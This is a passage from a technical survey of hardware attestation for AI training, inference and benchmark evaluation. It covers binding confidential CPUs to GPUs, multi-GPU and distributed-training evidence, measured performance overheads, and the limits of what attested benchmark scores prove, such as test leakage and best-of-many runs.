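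PAL\*M's formal verification assumes this link. Chantasantitam and colleagues justify the assumption by also assuming that the key exchange happens before the trust domain launches. But in Gu and colleagues' account, the driver that starts the exchange runs inside the virtual machine, so the exchange can't start until after the launch. Gu and colleagues also assume an attacker who can detach a GPU, reattach it or assign it to another CVM.

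Reassigning the GPU is a hard attack to carry out because a replacement wouldn't have the session keys, so it could neither read the data nor send back acceptable results. A reset also deletes the old GPU's keys and wipes its memory. But the software might respond to the lost connection by opening a session with the new GPU and continuing, while the evidence still contains the first GPU's token. To prevent this, the measured image should either stop the run or attest the new GPU and record the change.

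Some deployed systems already enforce parts of this. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the program that serves the language model starts only after the GPU has passed attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that rechecks all the GPUs on each machine at regular intervals and gives work only to machines that pass.

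Even a perfect link between the CPU and GPU doesn't show that the GPU ran the right sequence of programs. *WarpGuard* (2026) traces the execution of each GPU program and ties its launch to the place in the CPU's code that requested it. The system is a software prototype for embedded devices, and the paper describes joint attestation of CPU and GPU execution as underexplored.

### Several GPUs in one machine

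Large models need more than one GPU, and the GPUs exchange data constantly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. The first release of confidential mode allowed only one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns eight Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and the four switches that connect them to a single CVM. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

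Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CVM and the GPUs but not between the GPUs, because NVIDIA judged that encryption would slow the GPUs down too much. Someone who can tap the links or switches between the GPUs could read or alter the data, and a company that owns the server is well placed to do so.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink. NVIDIA supports confidential mode on up to eight linked B200 or B300 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports running models on eight B200s with the encryption on. In this setup, the switches can't send one GPU's data to several others at once, so programs that rely on this have to use a slower method. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the system was secure.

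The other planned change is to remove the staging buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe two standards that make this possible. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a TEE. The processor and the GPU must each support both standards, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through.

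Direct attachment would also make it easier to bind the CPU to the GPU. In Intel's version, the TDX module would control which device can reach the trust domain's private memory, and the hardware would mark and check the traffic from that device. The link currently depends on a driver encrypting each message correctly. With direct attachment, it would depend on the trusted components that already isolate the trust domain, and there would be fewer separate data paths that a programmer could forget to protect.

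Software support has lagged behind the hardware. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid's B200s still used staging buffers in June 2026.

| System | GPUs in one protected group | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, original mode | 1 | Encrypted, staging buffer | Not applicable |
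| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted, staging buffer | Not encrypted |
| B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted, staging buffer in the 2026 tests | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Protected, according to NVIDIA | Protected, according to NVIDIA |

The last row covers a whole rack of equipment. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them as a single security domain. If this works as described, a fairly large fine-tuning run could fit inside one domain, and a regulator would have far fewer links to check.

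### What evidence for a thousand GPUs would need

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M with one H100. They argue that it can extend to distributed training, in which each machine processes part of the dataset, because the multiset hashes from the different machines can be multiplied together:

MSH(D) = MSH(D₁) · MSH(D₂) · … · MSH(D_k)

where machine i reads the part D_i. In the earlier example with remainders modulo 101, suppose one machine reads the records with hashes 7 and 20 and reports 39, while a second reads the record with hash 33. Multiplying 39 by 33 gives 75 again, the reference value for the whole dataset. Each machine has to hash a record with its position in the whole dataset, not its position in that machine's part.

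The product shows that the machines together read the right records, but not that they trained one model on them. In the simplest form of distributed training, every machine holds a copy of the model and computes an update from its own records. The machines then average their updates, apply the average and move on to the next batch. A corrupt machine can read and hash its records correctly and then send a false update, which becomes part of every copy of the model. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave corrupt machines and the general verification of distributed training to future work.

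No published system attests a training run on a thousand GPUs. The components described so far suggest that, with eight GPUs per machine, the evidence would have to include 125 CVM quotes and 1,000 GPU tokens, plus 500 switch reports if the machines are Hopper systems. The regulator would also need a signed list of all the members and their roles, or the company could leave a machine out of the evidence and still let it contribute updates. *CCxTrust* (2024), a design for large clusters, merges the measurements of a TEE and a separate security chip into one report. This would reduce the number of documents, but someone would still have to establish that the list is complete.

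Each machine would also have to accept updates only from members on the list. In practice, the machines would attest each other and set up encrypted connections with keys tied to their quotes. This is awkward in fast clusters because their network cards usually read and write memory directly, and a CVM blocks outside devices from its private memory. Asad and Grunseid say that confidential mode makes transfers between machines structurally harder, but they did not measure those transfers.

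The evidence would then have to connect the starting model to the finished one. When a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU holds only some of the weights, so the final hash has to cover all the pieces in a fixed order. Long runs also fail partway, so the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model in progress, and resumes from the last one, often with a replacement machine. The replacement needs its own attestation, and the resumed run must start from a checkpoint with the right hash. The resumed run also rereads some records, so a single product for the whole run no longer matches the reference value. One solution is to compute a separate product between consecutive checkpoints and discard the products from lost work.

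One compromised machine can make the result wrong even when all this evidence is valid. In a cloud, an attacker may have to break into a particular customer's machine, but a company that wants to deceive a regulator can choose whichever of its 125 machines is easiest to break.

### Exclaves and federated learning

This problem has existed on a smaller scale for years in federated learning, where several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes to a central party, which combines them and returns a new model for the next round. Any participant might skip a step, swap its data or send a false update.

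*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets an auditor detect such deviations. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite it under an earlier name, VerifiableFL. Guo and colleagues object to using ordinary TEEs for this because the evidence they produce depends on secrets in memory. A machine may attest itself once and then use an encrypted connection for the rest of the training. An operator who extracts the connection's key through a side channel can send any update and still appear to be the attested machine.

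Their alternative is the exclave, an environment that protects integrity but not confidentiality. The operator can read everything inside but can't change what the program does. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor that the software can't read. This suits the running example well because the company already has the weights and the licensed data, so the regulator needs protection against changes but doesn't need secrecy inside the company's machine.

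After each task, the exclave signs a record containing a hash of the code and hashes of the inputs and outputs. Typical tasks are training on local data, adding noise for privacy, combining the updates and producing the new model. The auditor treats each record as a point in a graph and draws a link wherever the output hash of one record matches an input hash of another. Different kinds of cheating leave different traces:

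| Deviation | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| A participant changes the training code | A code hash that isn't on the approved list |
| Someone alters an update on its way | A missing link, because the hashes differ |
| A participant skips the privacy step | A link from training straight to aggregation |
| The central party ignores one participant | A missing link to that participant's update |
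| A participant changes its dataset between rounds | A different dataset hash |

This goes further than multiplying dataset hashes, because the records also cover the updates that pass between the machines. It works with any number of dishonest participants, as long as their hardware is sound. It can't detect whether a dataset was poisoned before training began. A record proves only that the computation ran at least once, so a participant could run it several times and submit the result it prefers.

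Guo and colleagues trained six small models with up to four participants. The largest was GPT-2, which they trained on four H100s. ExclaveFL reduced training speed by less than 12% compared with unprotected machines. It protects the datasets with dm-verity, whose hash tree is small, but in a separate test, sequential reads from the protected disk were 62% slower than ordinary reads outside a CVM. This had only a small effect overall because training spends most of its time computing.

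The prototype is less secure than the design. A true exclave on AMD hardware would require changing AMD's closed firmware, so Guo and colleagues put the signing key in a software security module that runs at a higher privilege level on the main processor. That module shares caches with programs the attacker controls, so the attacker might be able to learn the signing key, the only key that must stay secret, through a side channel.

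The H100's driver keeps the session keys for confidential mode in the CVM's memory. An operator who could read that memory, as the exclave design allows, could use the keys to forge messages to the GPU. The claim that integrity survives a complete leak therefore seems to hold for computation on the CPU but not on an H100. Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware might solve this, if software never handles the keys.

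Checking the records is unlikely to be the bottleneck for larger runs. In a test with artificial records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds, the auditor needed 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage. If both grow in proportion to the number of participants and the number of rounds, 125 machines exchanging updates 100,000 times would need about 40 minutes and 20 GB.

Producing the records would be much harder. Participants in federated learning exchange updates once per round, and each of the ten rounds in the GPT-2 test took about 20 minutes. Machines in a data centre exchange updates at every training step, which may take only seconds. Guo and colleagues needed 0.69 seconds to hash one gigabyte on a small virtual machine. At that rate, hashing one 16 GB update for a model with eight billion parameters would take 11 seconds. GPUs might hash faster. Otherwise, the machines could sign a record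 only at each checkpoint and rely on encrypted connections in between. However, those connections depend on the kind of secret keys that exclaves were meant to make unnecessary.

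## What attestation costs on language models

Attestation adds overhead in three ways for the company in the running example. Its work runs inside a TEE, where the processor and the GPU communicate more slowly. The trust domain hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. The hardware then produces a quote and a GPU token. PAL\*M's published overheads cover the hashing and the signed evidence but not any slowdown from the TEE itself, because Chantasantitam and colleagues compared each attested run with the same work done without attestation in the same trust domain.

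The two slowdowns multiply. If the TEE makes the work take a fraction a longer, and attestation makes the protected work take a fraction b longer, then

attested time = ordinary time × (1 + a)(1 + b)

With a at 10% and b at 5%, a ten-hour job takes about eleven and a half hours.

### The cost of the TEE itself

Asad and Grunseid measured the TEE's share of the overhead with paired runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload once in a trust domain with the GPUs in confidential mode and once in an ordinary virtual machine, using the same disks, model files and GPUs. They restarted the server between runs because earlier programs can leave a GPU in a state whose effects look like overhead from confidential mode. An early run without this precaution showed a 16% slowdown for a workload whose actual slowdown is 2%. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, a company that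 presumably benefits from low figures. They did not measure the overhead of attestation itself or the time a trust domain takes to start.

In their tests, the GPU's arithmetic ran at nearly full speed in confidential mode, but communication was slower. The processor must submit each small program, or kernel, that the GPU runs, and confidential mode raised the time per submission from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. These delays add up because a language model writes one token at a time, and each step can take about 180 submissions. In a test program that imitates this pattern, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as a unit, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

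Serving software can make the slowdown worse. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. With Qwen3-8B and 64 requests at once, confidential mode reduced the throughput of unmodified SGLang, a program for serving language models, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid then tested a patched version that gives the copying to a separate worker. With a 72-billion-parameter model, confidential mode slowed it by about 1% or less in most tests and by 6.5% in the worst.

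With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic causes a slowdown that software patches can't remove. MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. The loss depends heavily on answer length, because the most demanding exchange between GPUs happens while they process the prompt. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. Multiple-choice benchmarks have very short answers, so the loss when running one on a large model is probably closer to 14%.

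When eight GPUs train a model together, they exchange data at every step. With attestation, a training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A step for a model with about 43 billion parameters and a different design took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training slowdown as 10 to 13%, which excludes their run with 8-bit arithmetic, where a step took 18.0 seconds instead of 14.5, or 24% longer.

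PAL\*M's experiments used the older H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared ordinary and confidential machines rented from Google, each with one H100. Confidential mode reduced throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for Mistral-7B (15.0%) and from 994 to 820 for Qwen3-30B-A3B (17.5%). Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the confidential figure. The larger model's throughput also stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in ordinary mode. They didn't trace the cause of the slowdown, so their serving software may account for part of it, as it did on the B200.

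*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports an overhead of 4 to 8% on an H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite this figure to explain why they didn't measure an ordinary baseline. But that H100 was attached to an AMD processor, and the test covered only inference with Llama 2 7B. The overhead fell as batches and inputs grew, because the GPU then spent more of its time computing. *EnclaveX* describes the same pattern on an H200. Training moves much more data between the processor and the GPU, as *Confidential LLM Inference* notes, so that paper's figures are weak evidence about the overhead of fine-tuning.

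Duddu and He (2026) state in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that running in a TEE reduces performance by less than 7%. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark is one of the three that Duddu and He cite, measured losses more than twice as large.

The table converts these results to the extra time needed for the same work. A 39% loss of throughput, for example, means the work takes 64% longer.

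| Work | Hardware | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, inference | One H100, AMD processor | About 4–8% |
| Mistral-7B, inference | One H100, TDX | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, inference | One H100, TDX | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B, inference with unmodified software | One B200, TDX | 52–64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, inference with patched software | One B200, TDX | About 1%, at worst 7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, inference with patched software | Eight B200s, TDX | About 3% |
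| Training a model with 41 billion parameters | Eight B200s, TDX | 13%, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic |

### How Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M

The prototype's trust domain had 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. It ran on a server with the same model of Intel processor as in the Laminator tests and one H100 NVL GPU, which has its own 94 GB of memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

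They trained GPT-2 from scratch on BookCorpus. For fine-tuning, evaluation and inference, they used Llama-3.1-8B (15 GB), Gemma-3-4B (8 GB) and Phi-4-Mini (7 GB), quantising only Llama. They fine-tuned the models on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses, and evaluated them on MMLU and a translation test with 3,003 German and English sentence pairs. For inference, they asked questions about short texts, either singly or in a session of 50 prompts.

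The paper describes BookCorpus as 74 million unpublished novels. Its results show 9.25 million records for each of eight parallel workers, so 74 million is the number of records. The dataset takes 5.5 GB in memory, or about 74 bytes per record, which is roughly the length of one sentence.

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran most operations both with the dataset in memory, using one ordinary hash, and with it mapped from disk, using the multiset hash. All the test datasets would have fitted in the trust domain's memory, so the mapped results show the overhead the method would have on a larger dataset. A company with 5 GB of text could avoid most of that overhead by keeping the text in memory.

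### Two ways to calculate an overhead

PAL\*M's percentages are the added time divided by the total time, which already includes the added time. Laminator's are the added time divided by the baseline. A share of the total can never reach 100%, however slow attestation is. If attestation takes up a share p of the total time, the increase over the baseline is

p / (1 − p)

A single inference with Llama-3.1-8B took 14.5 seconds without attestation and 43.3 seconds with it. The added 28.8 seconds are 198% of the baseline time, or 66% of the total time with attestation. PAL\*M calculates overhead as a percentage of the total, so Laminator's highest overhead, 3955% of the baseline, would be 97.5% by that method.

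The percentages in the last column below are calculated from the paper's running times.

| Operation | Without attestation | With attestation | Overhead as reported | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute distribution, BookCorpus, mapped | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% | 74% |
| Preprocessing, 1% of BookCorpus, mapped | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 37.6% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2, mapped | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
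| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, mapped | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B, mapped | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B, in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Translation test, Llama-3.1-8B, mapped | 120.9 min | 121.6 min | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Single inference, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% | 198% |
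| Session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |

The smaller models have less to hash. With Gemma-3-4B, attestation made a single inference take 84% longer and a session 3.9% longer. With Phi-4-Mini, the increases were 123% and 7.2%.

The choice of denominator changes large overheads much more than small ones. According to the paper's abstract, common operations have an overhead below 11%. But by the paper's own method, two results with Llama-3.1-8B are slightly higher, at 11.2% for the mapped MMLU run and 11.4% for the session. If overhead is measured against the baseline, the mapped MMLU run with Phi-4-Mini also exceeds 11%.

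The smallest figures are hard to interpret. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B without attestation took 325 minutes with the data in memory and 362 minutes with the data mapped, an 11% difference unrelated to hashing. For Phi-4-Mini, the paper reports a fine-tuning overhead of 2.27% with mapped data, but the overhead calculated from the running times is only 1.4%. Attestation seems to add a few percent at most to the running time of fine-tuning, but differences of one percentage point are not a safe basis for comparing models.

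Suppose the company in the running example fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B, quantises it and runs MMLU, all on this hardware. With mapped data, the three jobs take 279 minutes without attestation and 284 with it. If confidential mode makes the work take 10% longer than on an ordinary machine, it accounts for about 25 of the 279 minutes. For jobs like these, the company would save more time by tuning its software for confidential mode than by speeding up the hashing.

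### Where the added time goes

In most of PAL\*M's experiments, hashing took far longer than producing the evidence. Producing the quote and the GPU token together took between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds, usually about one second, regardless of the model's size.

PAL\*M's one second is still much longer than the 17 to 32 milliseconds Laminator needed for an SGX quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues don't break the time down. Duddu and He, who used the same hardware configuration, start the attestation software before the first request arrives. In one of their tests, hashing and attestation took 6 to 11 milliseconds per user, excluding the initial hash of the model. Most of PAL\*M's time is therefore probably spent on start-up work or the GPU's evidence rather than the TDX quote.

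Hashing the model accounts for nearly all the extra time in a single inference. PAL\*M hashed the 15 GB of Llama-3.1-8B in 27 seconds, or about half a gigabyte per second, and the two smaller models at a similar rate. In the session, it hashed the weights once for all 50 prompts, so the session took only about 29 seconds longer than its baseline, almost the same extra time as for a single inference.

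The 14.5-second baseline for a single inference probably includes loading the model, since each prompt in the session took only about 4.5 seconds. In a service that keeps the model loaded, rehashing the weights for every answer would take several times as long as generating it.

For mapped datasets, the multiset hash took between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds per record. The time was almost the same for a sentence of 74 bytes as for a training record of 1,024 tokens, because most of it goes into arithmetic with 2048-bit numbers. The relative overhead therefore depends on how much other work the program does on each record:

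| Operation | Other work per record | Hashing per record |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute distribution | 3.8 ms | 2.5 ms |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Training GPT-2 | 43.1 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 311 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Translation test, Llama-3.1-8B | 2,416 ms | 2.3 ms |

The paper's figure of 40.5 milliseconds for MMLU doesn't match the length of the run. Without attestation, the program processed about 28,100 records in 7.8 minutes, or about 17 milliseconds per record. The MMLU run therefore has a higher overhead than GPT-2 training mainly because it does less work on each record. The weights account for only about 10 of the run's 75 seconds of hashing.

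Hashing a dataset takes less time when its records are longer. To compute the attribute distribution, each of the eight workers spent 393 minutes hashing separate sentences. An ordinary hash of the whole dataset in memory took three seconds. For training, preprocessing had already joined the sentences into records of 1,024 tokens, and hashing these took 24 minutes.

### Larger models and datasets

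A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each has a terabyte of weights, which would take about 33 minutes to hash at half a gigabyte per second. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, divided into records of 1,024 tokens, has about 14.6 billion records. At 2.44 milliseconds per record, the rate in the GPT-2 test, one processor core would take about 410 days to hash them.

Different cores can hash different records and multiply the results, so 1,000 cores would need about ten hours. A single SHA-256 hash of a file can't be divided this way, because each step depends on the previous one. The company can instead hash many pieces of the model at the same time and then hash the list of results. The verifier's reference value has to be computed from the same pieces in the same order.

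Hashing can also run while the GPU computes, although the prototype doesn't seem to do this in training. In the GPT-2 test, hashing took 23.9 minutes and made the run 23.8 minutes longer, so the GPU apparently waited for each hash. The GPU needed 43 milliseconds per record, so a program that hashed the next record while the GPU worked could avoid nearly all of this delay. The final steps can't overlap with training, because the program has to finish the model before hashing it and hash it before getting the quote.

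These extrapolations assume that the prototype's speeds hold at any scale, which is doubtful because they varied even within the PAL\*M results. Hashing the same Llama weights took 10 seconds in the MMLU runs instead of 27, and the paper doesn't explain why. At the faster rate, hashing a terabyte would take 11 minutes. But a terabyte is eight times the memory of the test machine's trust domain, so the program would have to read and hash the weights in pieces on their way to the GPUs, and a slow disk could delay the hashing.

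The estimate for the training data falls from 410 core-days to about 52 if each record holds 8,192 tokens, and it doubles if training makes a second pass through the data. It also assumes the speed of the Python prototype, and a compiled program would probably be much faster. Even the prototype is fast compared with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a computation by mathematics alone and have taken 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself for logistic regression, according to *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*.

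Neither estimate includes the overhead of linking evidence from many machines. The processor time for hashing records grows in proportion to their number, but a distributed run must also authenticate updates. PAL\*M's tests used one GPU and did not measure the time this takes.

### Hashing the weights once

A service can hash its model once and reuse the hash for every answer. In Duddu and He's system, the trust domain hashes the weights at start-up and includes that hash in every later attestation. Hashing took 58 to 68 seconds for models with seven to nine billion parameters. If that time includes hashing the separate eight-billion-parameter model that checks the answers, as one passage of the paper indicates, the rate is again about half a gigabyte per second.

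This would remove 27 of the 28.8 seconds that PAL\*M added to a single inference with Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the overhead from 198% to about 11% of the baseline. The overhead for the session would fall from 12.8% to about 1%. The company would still have to compute the hash each time it restarted the service or loaded another model.

The saving depends on the weights staying the same after the program hashes them. The trust domain and the GPU's firewall keep the host out, but a bug in the serving software could still let an attacker change the model from within. EVOLVE, a system that monitors for such interference, makes each request take 1.07 to 2.13 times as long in tests with small classifiers.

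### Signing answers with an attested key

Even with the weights left out, producing a quote for every answer is too slow for a busy service. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s in confidential mode produced about 5,700 tokens per second, or nearly three 2,048-token answers. If each quote took a second and the trust domain produced them one at a time, it couldn't keep up.

The remedy is to attest a signing key once, an approach that Laminator also used. On a language model it works as follows:

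1. When the service starts, the program in the trust domain generates a key pair and hashes the model.
2. The program puts a hash of the public key, the model's hash and the GPU token in the report field and requests a quote.
3. For each answer, it uses the private key to sign the customer's nonce together with hashes of the query, the answer and the model.
4. The customer checks the quote once. After that, the customer only has to check the signature on each answer.

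In Duddu and He's tests, signing with such a key was 13 to 24 times as fast as requesting hardware evidence each time. In one application, signing took between 0.4 and 0.6 milliseconds per user. The key works best with a stored model hash, which Laminator didn't have.

The disadvantage is that the private key stays in the trust domain's memory for as long as the service uses it. Somebody who extracts it through a side channel can sign false answers on any computer. Guo and colleagues designed exclaves to avoid this weakness. The company can limit the damage by generating and attesting a new key every hour, provided that customers reject old keys. Each attestation takes only one second.

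A key attested at start-up gives no fresh evidence about the GPU, so the program should replace the key whenever it switches GPUs.

### Attesting a batch of answers

If customers want evidence directly from the hardware, one quote can cover many answers. Duddu and He use a Merkle tree. With four customers, the program hashes each customer's request and answer to get L_A, L_B, L_C and L_D, and computes

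root = h(h(L_A ‖ L_B) ‖ h(L_C ‖ L_D))

The quote contains only the root. Customer C receives L_D and h(L_A ‖ L_B), recomputes the root from these and C's own request and answer, and compares it with the one in the quote. With 1,024 customers, each needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The program should add a secret random value to each customer's data before hashing, so that other customers can't guess short answers.

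The service can send each answer immediately, but it can send the evidence only after the batch fills up. This delay is acceptable for an audit, though not for a customer who wants to verify an answer before acting on it.

When Duddu and He went from two users to six in one application, the attestation overhead per user fell by 34 to 39%. They say this overhead falls in proportion to the number of users, but a fully shared overhead would have fallen by 67%. The program still has to hash and attest each user's own data, and batching doesn't reduce that work.

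Their overall overheads are at most 0.18% with hardware evidence. However, these figures leave out the initial hash of the model, and the baseline is a slow system in which a second model checks every answer, a step that alone takes 8.6 seconds. The same attestation would be a larger percentage of an ordinary chatbot's response time.

### Reusing evidence about datasets

For mapped data, computing an attribute distribution and preprocessing have the highest overheads, but a company needs to do them only once per dataset version. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that later operations can reuse the evidence. If the company fine-tunes ten models on the licensed text, the regulator can use one preprocessing quote for all ten.

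Binding an ordinary hash to a multiset hash is also a one-time step. Binding 1% of BookCorpus took 337.5 seconds with eight workers. At that rate, the whole dataset would take more than nine hours, longer than the entire GPT-2 training run. A company that trains one small model may find this excessive and could instead keep the dataset in memory, where an ordinary hash is enough.

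## What an attested benchmark score or response proves

The company in the running example can now give the regulator a signed test score and each customer a signed answer. But the regulator wants to know whether the model has the ability the test is meant to measure, and customers want to know whether the service always runs the model it advertises.

### Two systems for attesting scores

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider won't release its weights. The auditor won't release the questions, because a provider that had them could train on them. Both send their secrets to a TEE:

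1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a test set.
2. The TEE starts, generates a key pair and publishes a quote containing the public key.
3. The provider and the auditor each check the quote. The provider then encrypts the model with a key that only this TEE can recover, and the auditor does the same with the program and the questions.
4. The TEE runs the program in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the measurements.
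5. The program outputs a single result. The TEE signs it together with hashes of the model, the program and the test set, and publishes the evidence in a public log.

Limiting the output to one result matters because a test program that could print anything could print the weights.

A second TEE serves the model to customers. It downloads the published evidence and runs a model only if its hash matches the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the query, the answer and the audit result.

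Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's technology for splitting off an isolated virtual machine from a rented one. Nitro Enclaves have no GPU, so the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B with its weights reduced to 4 bits. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ToxicChat and a summarisation test. ToxicChat is a collection of real user prompts, some of which try to provoke harmful answers.

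| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much because the host reserves some cores, so the enclave needed a machine twice the size. Schnabl and colleagues also report that it cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by their own prices that figure is for an ordinary CPU, and the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. The H100 tests described earlier,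 where confidential mode made inference take about a fifth longer, suggest that the overhead could be much lower.

Everyone has to trust Amazon, which makes the TEE and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on TEEs from several makers, so that each verifier can pick the evidence it trusts. But a flaw in any one of these TEEs could expose the weights or the questions.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, describes a similar "clean room" that it worked on with Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The auditor brings the test, the lab brings its weights and serving code, and only the results leave.

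*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) presents a more general certification service. The owner of a dataset, a model or a piece of software uploads it with a program that computes one of its properties. A controller in an SGX enclave passes both to a CVM, which runs the program without network access and returns hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. The controller signs these hashes, and anyone can check the resulting certificate, even after the enclave has shut down. In one test, the service ran GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, on SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. This took 65 minutes on a machine with an H100 and produced a 25 KB certificate.

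Because CACTEE lets the owner supply the program, a verifier has to read that program before trusting the score. The program's hash may not identify everything that ran, because the CVM downloads the program's dependencies when it builds the software. Unless the build file specifies exact versions, the same program could run with different libraries a month later. Akkus and Rimac also assume that the owner and the operator of the service don't collude, which is harder to accept if the company in the example runs the service itself.

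### One model with four scores

Schnabl and colleagues report several MMLU scores for what most people would call the same model. The 4-bit version scored 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding answers the program couldn't parse. The 16-bit version scored 58.9%. Llama's published score is 66.7%, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference from their 58.9% to the prompt, which included five worked examples for the published score.

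A company could get a valid signature for any of these. The regulator therefore has to know which program produced the 71% and read how it words the questions and handles malformed answers. Two attested scores are comparable only if the same program produced both.

The protocol also lets a TEE make the 4-bit version and sign a statement linking it to the original. Schnabl and colleagues think this can help convince others that testing the smaller version is a valid approximation. Their scores for the two versions differ by 7.5 percentage points, partly because the two setups also used different context sizes. The signed link therefore shows where the smaller model came from, but it is little evidence of how well the original would score.

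### A test set that leaked into training

Suppose the company's model can answer 60% of questions of this kind, but a share c of the test questions was in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score is then

c + 0.6 × (1 − c)

If 27.5% of the questions leaked, the score is 71%. The evaluation evidence would be the same as for a model that had never seen the test.

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct defence. When an auditor tests a model through an ordinary online service, the provider receives every question and can save it for the next training run. In Attestable Audits the questions stay in the TEE, so an auditor can reuse them. Secrecy doesn't help with MMLU, whose questions have been public since 2020, or with a private test that an auditor compiled from public exams.

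Another defence is for the company to publish the hash of its finished model in a public log before the auditor writes the questions. The model then can't have trained on those questions, although it may have trained on something very similar. The auditor needs new questions for every model, which is expensive and makes scores harder to compare between models.

With attested training, a regulator could also ask for a direct comparison of the training data and the test set. A reviewed program would load both into a TEE and count how many test questions appear in the training data, without showing either file to anyone. The count would include exact copies but miss most paraphrases and translations. It also wouldn't cover the base model's training data, which the company usually doesn't have.

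The test's publisher could also put the questions' release date in the certificate where it confirms the hash t, but the certificate can't show who has read the questions.

### The best of many runs

An attested score describes one run. If the company runs the test 20 times and publishes only the best result, the quote for that result is as valid as the quotes for the other 19.

The gain depends on how much the score varies. Suppose each run draws 500 random questions from a large pool, and the model would get 67% of the whole pool right. The standard deviation of its score is

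√(0.67 × 0.33 / 500) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The best of 20 such runs scores 71% on average, which is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If every run uses the same 14,042 questions from MMLU, the score varies only because the model picks its words partly at random, and the best of 20 runs is less than one point above the mean. Schnabl and colleagues measured scores of 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% for the same 4-bit model on three machines, and attribute the differences to this randomness.

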